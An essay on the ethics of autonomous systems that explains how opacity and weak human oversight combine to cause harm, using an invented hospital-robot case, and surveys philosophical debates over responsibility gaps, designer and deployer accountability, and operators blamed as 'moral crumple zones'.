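# The Ethics of Autonomous Systems: Opacity, Weak Human Oversight and Harm Through Design

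## How an autonomous system can cause harm that nobody chose

The ethics of autonomous systems is the branch of applied ethics that deals with machines and programs that act without a person directing them at the time. It covers self-driving cars, weapons that select targets, software that helps government offices decide who gets a benefit, and AI agents, which pursue a task over many steps by operating other software with few human instructions in between. People in the field ask who is accountable when such a system hurts someone, and what would have prevented the harm. Both questions are hardest to answer when nobody intended or foresaw the harm. That tends to happen when people cannot see how a system works, when nobody is well placed to stop it, and when it runs in a setting that its makers could not fully describe.

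### Autonomy and oversight

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out, without human input at the moment of action, tasks that normally need human judgement. A narrower definition in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) also requires that nobody is overseeing the system at the time, which would exclude driver-assistance software with an attentive driver behind the wheel. The wider definition suits ethics better, because people often disagree about whether the watching person makes any difference, and a definition should not settle that. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) distinguishes autonomy from automation, defined as machinery that follows fixed rules with predictable results. This ties autonomy to unpredictability. It is clearer to separate autonomy from unpredictability and ask what each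 contributes to harm.

Calling a machine "autonomous" does not imply that it governs itself. SAE International, an engineers' association that publishes a widely used vocabulary for driving automation, avoids the word partly because even the most advanced driving systems run algorithms and follow their users' commands. Wood and Rebera likewise hold that machines execute processes and do not, strictly speaking, decide or choose. They also count moral responsibility among the capacities that people have and machines lack, so if anyone must answer for a harm, it will be a person or an organisation.

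Human oversight means that a person watches a system in operation and can correct or stop it. Writers on weapons use three phrases for that person's role. A person is in the loop if the system waits for approval of each action, and on the loop if the system acts on its own while the person watches and can intervene. People are out of the loop, or off it, if nobody can intervene. These definitions appear in Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, and lawyers such as DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, still cite them.

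The phrases describe an arrangement for supervision, which may or may not work. Human Rights Watch therefore counts a supervised weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision is so limited that humans are effectively out of the loop. Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured developing such weapons, similarly conceded that an operator who merely rubber-stamps each attack provides no effective oversight. Sometimes speed alone makes supervision ineffective. Wood and Rebera give the example of high-frequency trading, where no human is fast enough to step in.

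For cars, the standard vocabulary comes from SAE International's *J3016* (2021), which sorts driving automation into numbered levels. Levels 2 and 4 matter most for questions of responsibility. A Level 2 system both steers and controls speed, but it can recognise and respond to only some of what happens on the road, so the driver is "on the loop", watching for the rest and correcting the system where needed. A Level 4 system does all of the driving within its operating domain, which is the set of conditions it was designed for, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and hours. If something fails, it brings the car to a safe stop by itself, so the person inside is a passenger and may be asleep. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, tells consumers that every vehicle on sale in the country still needs the driver's full attention at all times.

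By SAE International's definition, a Level 4 system monitors the limits of its domain and will not operate outside them. The definition of Level 2 does not guarantee this, so the driver may be the only check on where the system runs as well as on how it drives.

### Where opacity comes from

A system is opaque when the people who use, oversee or are affected by it cannot tell how it reaches its outputs or what it will do. Opacity has three main sources, which call for different remedies.

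One source of opacity is secrecy. A company may guard its code and training data as trade secrets, and an army or police force may classify them. Someone understands the system, or could, but the people it affects are not allowed to examine it.

Another source of opacity is lack of expertise, which the sociologist Jenna Burrell called technical illiteracy. A nurse, a driver or a judge may not understand a system's documents even when they are public. This kind of opacity depends on what the observer knows, so the system's engineer can still understand it.

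The last source is the system itself. Modern machine-learning models contain so many adjustable numbers and connections that a competent engineer with full access cannot trace how an input becomes an output. Wood and Rebera add that developers may retrain a model within weeks or months, replacing it before anyone has finished reviewing it. Learning adds to the problem because part of the program comes from statistical patterns in the data, and the developers may not know which part. Some systems can rewrite their own code while running, and afterwards nobody can be certain which code was in use. But programs built from explicit rules can generally be inspected, and so can some small learned models.

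Not knowing how a system reaches its outputs is different from not knowing what it will do. Most people have no idea how a lift controller works, but they know what the lift will do, and that is enough to use it safely. Opacity is dangerous when it leaves people unable to predict when a system will fail.

### What makes an environment complex

That inability matters more in complex environments. An environment is complex when many parties act in it and react to one another, when it produces situations that were absent from testing, and when the system's presence changes it. A city street has all of these features. Cyclists and drivers react to one another, and a sofa may fall off a lorry. If local drivers learn that an automated car always yields, they may start cutting in front of it, so the car meets different traffic from the traffic its makers tested it in.

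Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, attribute much of the difficulty of showing that automated driving is safe to the open environment in which it operates. They argue that more automation in such an environment produces complexity that nobody designed, which leaves safety engineers uncertain. Burton, Habli and Lawton (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, describe a semantic gap, which arises when engineers cannot completely specify what a system is supposed to do. A designer can list every state a lift may be in, but not every situation that may occur on a street, and a test shows only how the system behaved in the situations that somebody thought to include.

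Where an automated vehicle operates can affect the technical difficulty more than its level of automation does. SAE International notes that driverless airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades, on fixed courses behind barriers that keep everyone else out. Building a less automated system for open roads, with mixed traffic and bad weather, is a much harder technical problem.

### Why opacity and weak oversight are worse together

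Wood and Rebera argue that opacity and autonomy compound each other. In their example, a security service uses image-recognition software that learned from data to flag threats. In the first version, the software only advises. It flags an unarmed person for reasons in its training that no user could have predicted. An officer checks the footage, sees no weapon, and takes no further action. In the second version, the same software is built into a weapon that selects and attacks targets. The same mistake now leads directly to an attack, possibly beyond the range of the operator's connection, where nobody can call it off.

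Opacity prevents the army from keeping the weapon away from places where it makes that mistake. Users who do not know what kinds of mistake the software is prone to, or why, cannot tell which places those are.

An autonomous system can be predictable, like the airport shuttle. Nobody supervises the shuttle from moment to moment, but people live with it easily because they know what it will do and can arrange its surroundings accordingly. When an opaque system only gives advice, a person can still stop an error, and a predictable autonomous system can be kept where it does no harm. A system that is both opaque and autonomous has neither safeguard.

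That conclusion needs some qualification. The officer in the first version has the footage, the time to look at it, and the willingness to overrule the machine. Without any one of these, the adviser starts to resemble the weapon, and experiments are needed to find out how often real supervisors have all three. Some of the other safeguard also remains, because people can confine a machine they do not understand with crude measures such as a walking-pace speed limit, a light load or a fence. These measures cap the damage from any error, whatever its cause, but make the machine less useful. Opacity takes away the more precise option of ruling out the dangerous conditions and allowing the rest.

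In one invented case, a hospital runs six robots that carry medicines from the pharmacy to the wards. A vision model trained on video of hospital corridors labels the obstacles their cameras pick up. The robots leave 80 centimetres around anything labelled a person and 20 around anything labelled furniture. One nurse has a tablet with a stop button for all six. One evening, beds line a corridor because a ward is moving to another floor. The staff have learned that the robots keep to the middle, so they walk close to the walls and steer patients there too. A patient leaning on a drip stand stops to rest between two beds. The training video contained few drip stands, and the model labels the patient, the stand and the beds as one stretch of furniture. A robot passes at 20 centimetres, and its wheel catches the stand. The patient falls and breaks a hip while the nurse with the tablet is in a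 side room changing a dressing.

If a porter pushed the cart himself and the same vision model only labelled what was on a display, a wrong label would do no harm, because he could see the patient. If the robot were an older type that follows a painted line whatever is in the way, the staff would keep beds and patients off the line. When the learned model steers and the nurse is elsewhere, the patient has neither protection. Changes in the corridor also contribute to the harm, since testing did not include the ward move and the robots themselves had changed where people walked.

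### Design choices and deployment choices

Nobody chose the fall in the hospital case, but people made many choices that led up to it, including design choices by those who built the system. The builders set a threshold (how sure the model must be before the robot gives an obstacle only the clearance for furniture) and a default (whether the robot carries on or halts when the model is unsure). They put the stop button on a tablet rather than on the robot, where a passer-by could have reached it. They also chose what the system records. If the robots log their positions but not the model's labels, an investigator can find out where the robot was but may never learn why it passed so close.

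The operating domain is also a design choice. In driving automation, SAE International lets the manufacturer determine a feature's automation level and domain and define its proper use. It notes that a domain's limits may reflect expected revenue or efforts to manage business risk, as well as what the technology can do.

The deployer, the person or organisation that puts the system to use in a particular setting, makes the deployment choices: where the system runs, among whom, and under what supervision. The hospital sent the robots out on the evening of the ward move, along a corridor used by frail patients, and assigned a nurse who had patients of her own to watch six machines. Someone still makes such choices when a system has no driver or operator. SAE International uses the term "dispatching entity" for whoever checks that a driverless vehicle is ready and puts it into service.

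Design and deployment choices can be hard to separate. A company that builds a driverless taxi and also runs the fleet makes both. Design also limits what a deployer can do, since a hospital cannot supervise a robot through a control that the robot lacks, or avoid a weakness that the maker never disclosed. But people make both kinds of choice before the system acts, so they can still exercise judgement over these choices even when they can no longer do so over the action itself.

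### Control, knowledge and four views of responsibility

Whether anyone is to blame for the patient's fall depends on two traditional philosophical conditions for moral responsibility, which go back to Aristotle. He held that people are not to blame for what they do under compulsion or, in many cases, through ignorance.

The control condition requires that what happened depended on the person in the right way, which is possible even if the person was not directly operating anything. In the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's version, as summarised by Liu and Xu, a person has the relevant control if the action comes from a process that is the person's own and that responds to reasons, so that a strong enough reason against the action would have made a difference. The knowledge condition requires that the person knew, or should have known, what he or she was doing and what might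 come of it. Ignorance does not excuse a person when it is itself a fault, as when a driver fails to see a cyclist because she never looked in the mirror.

Autonomy weakens the control of the people present, and opacity weakens the knowledge of nearly everyone. In the hospital, the nurse had a stop button but no warning and no view of the corridor. The manager who scheduled the robots controlled when they ran but knew nothing about how the model labelled drip stands. The engineer knew that the model would sooner or later meet objects it had rarely seen, though not which ones, and had no say over the ward move. Together they had a fair amount of control and knowledge, but perhaps none of them had enough of both. The engineer meets the knowledge condition if she only had to know that some unfamiliar object would one day confuse the model, but she may not if she had to foresee this kind of accident.

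There are four main views on cases like this one. Some philosophers hold that in certain cases nobody meets both conditions, which leaves a responsibility gap, meaning a harm that it seems someone should answer for but no one can. Others hold that designers and deployers must answer for the harm because they chose to put an opaque machine among people who could not stop it. A third view is that people must keep meaningful control, which requires that the system respond to the relevant human reasons and that its outcomes trace back to a person who understands it. The fourth view, from safety engineering, is that nobody should deploy such a system until they have shown with evidence that it is acceptably safe for that use in that setting.

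## The view that some harms leave nobody responsible

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines would regularly cause harm for which no person is responsible. The patient's fall may be an example. One of his concerns was fairness to the people who build and run such machines. He argued that blaming them would be unjust because they cannot control what the machines do.

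### Matthias's argument about learning machines

Matthias begins with the usual rule that an operator is responsible for a machine that works as its manufacturer specified, because the manual tells her what to expect and so puts her in control. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. A man who burns down his house with a candle has himself to blame, but if the candle explodes, its maker is at fault. Occasionally neither the operator nor the manufacturer is responsible, and society absorbs the cost. In Matthias's example, a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover by radio, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm.

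He then changes the example so that the rover steers itself and learns. It stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, notes how hard each crossing was, and avoids ground that looks difficult. It falls into a hole anyway. The operator gave no command, and the programmer can say that the method was sound and that the rover relied on experience it had gathered on Mars. The general argument runs:

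1. Responsibility for an outcome requires enough control and knowledge.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot, even in principle, predict what it will do in a particular situation, so they lack that control and knowledge.
3. It is therefore unfair to hold them responsible for what it does.
4. Society must therefore either do without such machines or accept a responsibility gap.
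5. Such a gap is a serious loss. Matthias calls it a threat to society's moral framework and to the legal concept of liability.

He thinks doing without the machines is unrealistic, because tasks such as traffic control and medical diagnosis are too complex for programs with fixed rules.

Most of the dispute is about premise 2. Matthias supports it by describing how programmers have gradually lost control of their products. A programmer who writes every line of a program can find and fix every error, whereas one who trains a neural network can only test it. If the machine also learns by trial and error while in use, its maker has to let it make errors. His example is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting half an hour on the 34th floor. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the minimum in the long run,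 but could not have predicted or prevented that wait.

Matthias argues that statistics would not help. Even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, he says, errors are still possible, so the figure does not settle who is responsible. This seems too quick, because a building manager who knows how often a lift will fail knows something relevant to whether she should install it. Premise 2 also fails if it is enough to foresee the kind of harm, as the engineer of the hospital robots could. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warning, but he treats this as a separate matter.

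The premise is also stronger for machines that keep learning after release, because they change after their makers have tested them. If a model stops learning before release, its makers can at least test the exact product they ship.

### Sparrow's argument about weapons

Matthias considers only whether humans are responsible. His argument leaves a gap only if the machine cannot be responsible either, which Robert Sparrow (2007) argues in *Killer Robots*. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The aircraft has reasons for doing so, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should stand trial when the aircraft does it.

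He first considers the programmers, who he thinks are not responsible unless they were negligent. If they warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, the army accepted the risk. More importantly, a machine that learns from experience may make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

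The commanding officer is the next candidate. An officer who fires long-range artillery is responsible for shells that land off target, and armies prefer to treat autonomous weapons the same way. Sparrow accepts this for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But he argues that if a weapon really chooses its own targets, the officer does not control the choice, and it is unfair to punish her for it.

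The remaining candidate is the machine itself. Holding something morally responsible means treating it as a fit object of punishment, and Sparrow thinks punishment must involve suffering that people would take seriously. An army could dock a robot's wages or lock it up, but a victim's relatives would hardly think it had been punished for the death. A machine that could suffer in this way would be a moral person, and the army would gain nothing morally by sending it to die in a soldier's place.

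Sparrow also holds that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it. He argues that an army owes its enemies at least this much, and that the relatives of the dead have a right to know who killed them and why. He thinks nobody could answer for deaths caused by autonomous weapons, so he concludes that it would be wrong to use them. Not using them is the option in step 4 that Matthias thought unrealistic.

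Sparrow's argument applies to fewer machines than his paper's title suggests. He is discussing future weapons that act on something like their own beliefs and desires, and he says existing autonomous weapons raise no new questions of this kind. A drone whose image-recognition software mistakes a tractor for a tank is probably closer to the artillery shell in his comparison. Anyone who argues that the drone case leaves a responsibility gap has to rely on Matthias.

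Sparrow compares his future weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but too immature to be responsible. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, think this comparison counts against Sparrow. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, is plainly responsible for the killings they carried out. It is negligent to give dangerous tools to someone who is nearly competent to use them, just as it is to hand a learner driver the car keys and stay at home. They therefore reject step 3 for anyone who deploys a nearly autonomous robot. Sparrow could reply that arming a child is wrong in itself, whereas an officer might have good evidence that a robot makes fewer mistakes than her soldiers do. The charge of negligence would then need other support.

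### Four kinds of gap

Both arguments are mainly about blame, but people also expect other things from those responsible for a harm. *Responsibility Gaps*, a survey article, mentions apologies, explanations and compensation. It defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility leading theories allow people to assign and how much strong intuitions require, so there can be a gap even if somebody bears a little responsibility.

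Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish four kinds of responsibility gap. A gap in culpability arises when nobody is to blame, as in a road crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented. A gap in moral accountability arises when the people involved cannot explain their own actions to those affected, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient why the software reached its diagnosis. A gap in public accountability arises when officials cannot explain a decision to citizens, often because data analysts or private contractors made the real choices. A gap in active responsibility concerns the duty to prevent harm. For example, a manager may sincerely believe that her product's effect on privacy is not her concern, or soldiers may know the law but lack the training to use a new weapon lawfully.

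The case of the hospital robot that caught the drip stand shows that these gaps can occur separately. If the robot had stored every label its vision model produced, the hospital could trace the fall to the wrong label and explain this to the patient, though there might still be nobody to blame. If the robot had stored nothing, and a manager had ignored a written warning to keep the robots out of crowded corridors, the patient could blame the manager without ever learning why the robot came so close. In either version, if it was nobody's job to check the routes when a ward moved, there was a gap in the duty to prevent harm before the robots set out.

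A remedy for one kind of gap may therefore do little for another. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that explaining an accident afterwards does not show that anybody could have predicted it. They also think learning machines are only one source of gaps, because large bureaucracies and companies have long caused harm through many small contributions.

The handbook chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) denies that autonomous systems necessarily create a responsibility gap, and it distinguishes such gaps from this "problem of many hands". Its example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had left the doors open, another person had failed to check them, and the ship's design was poor. Several people were responsible, but it was hard to work out how much each had contributed. In a responsibility gap,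 no investigation could identify a responsible person because there is none.

### The argument applied to software agents

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies Matthias's argument to AI agents and observes that users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over what an agent does. Its behaviour depends on the developer's instructions, the user's request, the text it generates itself, and whatever it receives from tools and other agents. This makes it hard to blame any one individual. But nobody had complete control of the ferry either. To show a responsibility gap, one would have to show that nobody had enough control to be responsible, which is a much stronger claim.

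An agent with no human operator would be a better example of what Matthias had in mind. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) proposes that third parties and the state should have ways to hold accountable either such an agent itself or an associated entity, such as its owner, if one can be found. Sparrow's point about suffering is a good reason not to blame the agent, but it is less clearly a reason to stop a court from freezing the agent's funds.

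*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the gap a "mirage". It argues that because systems built to optimise a goal cannot bear any responsibility, all of it falls on designers, deployers and operators. But Sparrow agrees that such machines bear no responsibility, and this is one of his reasons for thinking there is a gap. The paper's conclusion follows only if every harm carries a fixed amount of responsibility that somebody must bear. Without that assumption, one still has to show that the people involved had enough control and knowledge to be responsible.

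*AUDITA* (2026) describes a system that keeps certified records of what agents did and uses them to identify what caused a bad outcome. The system is meant to close the gaps in culpability and public accountability. Such records could be very useful when someone was at fault and the difficulty is proving it, but they cannot show that anyone was at fault if nobody could have known better.

### Whether the gap is any worse than with other risky tools

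Simpson and Müller's second, more general reply is to premise 5. Engineers build a bridge to what they call a tolerance level, meaning the reliability it needs given its cost, its value and who would bear the risk of a collapse. An engineer who put too much sand in the concrete is to blame if the bridge falls. But if a well-built bridge collapses in a flood that comes once in 300 years, nobody is to blame, and this is no reason to stop building bridges. They say much the same about robots in war. They accept that nobody will be to blame for some deaths, but they reject Sparrow's view that this alone makes the weapons impermissible. They judge a weapon by whether it distributes risk fairly.

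Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that some gaps in blame are tolerable, but they object that this reply assumes an answer to the hard question of what reasonable care requires. There are established standards of care for building a bridge, but still no agreed standards for learning systems. Simpson and Müller think the risk of failure should be as low as is technologically feasible, but their critics fear that this would leave the decision mostly to engineers.

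Simpson and Müller's example of the malaria drug mefloquine seems to fit learned models better than their bridge example does. Mefloquine makes some patients hallucinate. A regulator cannot judge whether the drug is acceptable from a single hallucination and has to look at the rate among everyone who took it. A regulator could assess a diagnostic model in the same way, without being able to explain any particular error. Matthias is right that a victim cannot learn who is responsible from a failure rate, but the rate does help a regulator decide whether to allow the machine at all. The comparison gets weaker if the developer keeps retraining the model or a hospital uses it on a new group of patients, because the old rate may no longer apply.

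Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, criticise a similar argument from tolerable risk. They say that an employee who makes fewer mistakes than his colleagues is still responsible if he does something morally wrong. That is true, but the employee in their example has done something wrong, whereas it is disputed whether a careful manufacturer has.

A more radical reply is that step 4 does not describe a gap at all. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, attributes this view to the philosopher Daniel Tigard. On this view, either the harm traces back to a responsible person, or nobody is a fitting target for blame and it is a mistake to demand one. Defenders of the gap can answer that people still demand someone to blame after learning that there is no fitting target, and that a moral theory ought to take this seriously.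 Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, suggest that the debate has reached an old disagreement over how much reactions such as resentment should count in a theory of responsibility. If so, more facts about the machines are unlikely to settle it.

### Taking responsibility without being at fault

Champagne and Tonkens propose another way to avoid the gap in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*. A person of sufficiently high standing could volunteer to accept responsibility for a robot's actions, which they call "blank check" responsibility. This denies premise 1, because the person's acceptance takes the place of control.

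Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke call this scapegoating. They add that it would not work for self-driving cars, whose users hold no high office. They also reject what Taddeo and Blanchard call a "moral gambit", in which people who use a machine knowing that it may go wrong become responsible if it does. They say that a tourist who knows she might be mugged is not responsible if she is. This is not a very good comparison, because the tourist mainly puts herself at risk, while someone who deploys a weapon or a car puts other people at risk and more plausibly owes them something afterwards.

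They propose that a machine has no right to act freely, so its user has to lend it his. Since that right comes with a duty to respect other people's rights, the user answers for what the machine does. They expect this to encourage careful use and push companies towards safer products. Sparrow's worry about the officer applies here too, since the user may have taken every precaution and still be punished for something he did not control. The expected benefits would be a reason to adopt the rule, but they would not show that the user deserves blame.

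People sometimes accept responsibility for things that were not their fault. If a gentle dog unexpectedly bites a guest, its owner will normally apologise and pay the doctor. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) mentions a similar view from the philosopher Goetze, on which a person can be vicariously responsible for what happened because they are morally entangled with it. Such responsibility could close some of the gaps in responsibility. An officer who has agreed in advance to answer for a weapon owes the victims' families an account, even though she is not to blame, and she has a strong reason to check the weapon before using it.

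### Compensation without blame

Victims often need money, and a legal system can provide it without finding anyone at fault. Matthias notes that societies use taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents. Danaher describes a European Commission report on automated vehicles that lists a compensation gap separately from the culpability gap, and he suggests that social insurance funds could pay for unexpected harm. The reply is that much of the loss is financial and can be compensated, which challenges premise 5 but not the first four steps.

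This seems right about compensation. A fund could even compensate people harmed by a software agent whose owner nobody can find, if the industry or the public had paid into it beforehand. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that victims can be compensated without anyone learning who was responsible or how to prevent the next accident. Liability law generally requires a provable harm, so it does not cover reckless conduct that happens to hurt nobody. Rich companies may also treat the payments as a cost of doing business. The grieving relatives in Sparrow's example would still want to know why the soldiers died.

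### Danaher's case for welcoming some gaps

Danaher goes further and argues that some gaps are good, namely those that arise in tragic choices, where every option violates a serious obligation. A doctor who can save an 80-year-old or a 50-year-old, but not both, will wrong somebody whatever she does. People deal with such choices by pretending that they are not tragic, by passing them to someone else, or by making them and living with the guilt. Passing them on usually just moves the distress to another person. A machine feels no distress, so Danaher thinks it could sometimes take over these choices with less distress to people. This would work only if people stopped looking for someone to blame for the result. He accepts that there may be a gap, as in step 4, but denies premise 5 for these cases.

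He adds the conditions that the machine be reliable and weigh the competing claims, and that people not hand over so many choices that they lose the ability to make them.

The obvious objection is that somebody still decides to use the machine. Danaher discusses Ezio Di Nucci's argument that hospital managers who let software divide up a budget are as responsible for the outcome as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that a decision to delegate can be blameless even if the choice that follows is tragic, just as two parties can reasonably send a dispute to an arbitrator. He also thinks that, arguably, nobody should be responsible for the outcome of a tragic choice even when a person makes it. This makes his position easier to defend, but it also means that the machine is not really what removes the blame.

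To avoid responsibility, companies may also describe ordinary failures as tragic choices. Danaher answers that people should openly discuss whether a choice really is tragic before they delegate it. Many of the cases in this debate would not count as tragic. No conflict between equally serious obligations arose in the case of the aircraft that bombed surrendering soldiers, or in that of the hospital robot, which could have left the patient another 60 centimetres.

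## The view that designers and deployers must answer

Some philosophers think the designers and deployers who chose how close the hospital robot could pass to furniture, and whether to run it during a ward move, must answer for the patient's fall. The designers and deployers didn't know the patient would fall that evening, but they could have known that a similar accident would happen sooner or later, and they put the robots in the corridor anyway.

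### Foreseeing a kind of accident

Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap relies on the claim that nobody can predict what a learning machine will do in a particular situation. Even if that is true, responsibility may not require that kind of prediction. A council that switches off the traffic lights at a busy junction can predict roughly how many crashes a year will follow, even though it cannot predict who will crash or when. Nobody would excuse the council on the grounds that it could not name the victims in advance.

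Developers of learned models often have unusually exact knowledge of this kind because they measure error rates before release. In the philosophy doctoral thesis *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) counts a harm as foreseen if it falls within an error rate that the makers knew about and accepted, even if they did not want the harm.

People also release the system, and they have full control over whether they do. The usual comparison is with a drunk driver. By the time she hits a child she has little control of the car and little idea of what she is doing, but she is responsible because she chose to get drunk and then chose to drive. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning "tracing" because it traces responsibility back to a time when the person still had control and knowledge.

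Deciding how broadly to describe the kind of accident is difficult. Every ladder maker can foresee that somebody will get hurt, but it would be absurd to blame them for every fall. Nobody could have foreseen that a robot's wheel would catch a drip stand between two beds on the evening of a ward move. Useful descriptions lie between these extremes, for example that the model will misclassify a patient attached to equipment as furniture. This description is useful because an engineer who had thought of it could have taken a precaution, such as adding drip stands to the training video or keeping the robots out of corridors where patients walk.

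By that standard the hospital engineer is a borderline case. She knew only that the model would encounter objects it had rarely seen. That was a reason to make the robots halt when the model's confidence was low, but a model can be wrong about an unfamiliar object and still report high confidence. She could have made the robots keep 80 centimetres away from everything, although they might then have been unable to use the narrower corridors. Whether she should have done so depends on how often the model was likely to make such mistakes, and on whether anyone had tried to find out.

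### Porter on harms that nobody foresaw

Porter is mainly interested in the remaining harms, which careful people did not foresee and were not negligent in missing. Her examples are all invented. A missile destroys a terrorist group's munitions factory, as planned, but the debris contaminates a village's only clean water. A homework assistant gives a 17-year-old graphic accounts of Nazi experiments on children, because its developers had screened out racist and sexist language but had not thought about this kind of content. A self-driving car is slow to detect a child in the striped shadows of a row of trees. A care-home robot that adapts to each resident wrenches a man's shoulders when he gives an unusual instruction just as a lawnmower starts outside.

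Porter accepts that in some of these cases nobody had enough control or knowledge when the harm occurred, but she denies that this leaves a responsibility gap. People who put such a system to work, she argues, are delegating to it. They start the task, let the system take their place, and authorise it to do so. Starting something is not enough by itself, since a person who organises a cricket match is not responsible when the ball knocks out a fielder. But when people authorise a stand-in to act in their place, Porter argues, what it does is as attributable to them as if they had done it themselves. In her view, three groups delegate in this sense: the developers who set the system's limits, the regulators who approve it, and the users or managers who hand the task over.

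"Attributable" here means only that others may fairly call on these people to explain themselves and may judge the explanation. Porter thinks that they escape blame only if they were not negligent, they considered whether the risk was fair, including who would bear it and whether those people could refuse it, and the system serves a purpose good enough to justify the risk. On this account, a care home that uses lifting robots to spare its residents pain may be blameless if one malfunctions and injures someone. A company that sent the same robot round a shopping centre as a publicity stunt would be to blame for the same injury, however carefully it had tested the machine.

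The weak point is the phrase "as if I had done it". The drunk driver is responsible partly because everyone knows what drunk driving leads to. Porter extends tracing to harms that nobody could reasonably have expected, and the comparison with human stand-ins does not obviously support this. If a manager carefully chooses a reliable courier who then does something bizarre, people will ask why she chose him, but few would treat her as though she had done it herself. Porter sometimes makes the more modest claim that people must answer for their decision to delegate, which is much easier to accept. It would close what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call the gap in accountability, because somebody would always owe the victim an explanation, but a gap in culpability would sometimes remain, since people who met all three conditions would not be to blame. To that extent, Porter is closer to Matthias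 than her conclusion suggests.

### Nissenbaum's four barriers

On this view, somebody nearly always has to answer, so its defenders need to explain why it so often looks as if nobody does. In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that the way people make, sell and talk about computer systems hides those who are responsible, and she described four barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applies these barriers to machine learning.

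One barrier is the problem of many hands, familiar from the ferry disaster. Software comes from large organisations where no one person makes all the decisions, and it runs alongside other companies' software and hardware. Machine learning involves still more people, since one group frames the problem and chooses the data, another trains the model, and another monitors it in use. They may start from a general-purpose model that a different company trained. If that model does badly at a specialised task, the fault may lie with the company that failed to state its limits or with the one that failed to check them. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing such harms as a technical challenge that people can meet.

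Another barrier is the habit of treating bugs as inevitable. Once programmers have a tool that catches a certain error, that error is no longer inevitable, and leaving it in is sloppy work. Machine learning makes the excuse more plausible, since even the best models make some mistakes. If a skin-cancer detector was 94% accurate in testing, its developers can describe each missed tumour as an expected error. If its accuracy later drops, they can call that a bug too, even if the reason is that they tested it on the wrong patients.

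People also blame the computer itself, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet for a shooting. A subtler version is to point out that the detector stayed within its guaranteed error rate, but people chose the model and the data and decided that 94% was good enough. A failure rate may help a regulator decide whether to allow a product, but it does not excuse the people who accepted it.

The fourth barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claim strong property rights over their products but use licence terms to disclaim responsibility for the damage those products do. Some refuse independent audits on the grounds that their systems are trade secrets. Cooper and colleagues add that makers of robots and vehicles, such as Tesla with its Autopilot driver-assistance system, shift blame onto the user.

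Nissenbaum and Matthias offer rival explanations of why victims find nobody to hold responsible. Nissenbaum's account cannot show that Matthias is always wrong. From outside, a case where the guilty person is well hidden looks much the same as one where nobody is guilty, and the only way to tell them apart is to examine what people knew and decided.

### The moral crumple zone

People sometimes find someone to blame too quickly. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the title term for a human operator who takes the blame for a failure over which he or she had little control. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator of an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

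Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling system. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and the cooling water drained out. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank. That tank stayed full, which led them to think there was too much water and switch off the backup pumps. Less than two weeks later, a *Los Angeles Times* headline attributed the accident mainly to human error. The plant's managers had known about the trouble with the pipe for weeks and had chosen not to shut down the reactor to fix it.

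The second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose, and the aircraft stalled. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose. But the angle had become so extreme that the computer rejected the readings and stopped the stall warning. Whenever the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned, as if he had done the wrong thing. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. American news reports focused on the crew, but Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this aircraft.

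Elish adds that when regulators certify autopilots, they count one as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover itself causes an accident, the equipment has still met its standard, and the pilot is the only part left that can have failed.

Elish picked her two accidents to illustrate an idea, so they cannot show how often operators are blamed for a system's failures, and the operators in both did make serious mistakes. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer and not the technicians. By the time the public heard about the overdoses, investigators had spent months on the causes and had traced the fault to the manufacturer. So operators seem most likely to be blamed when an accident makes the news before anyone has investigated it.

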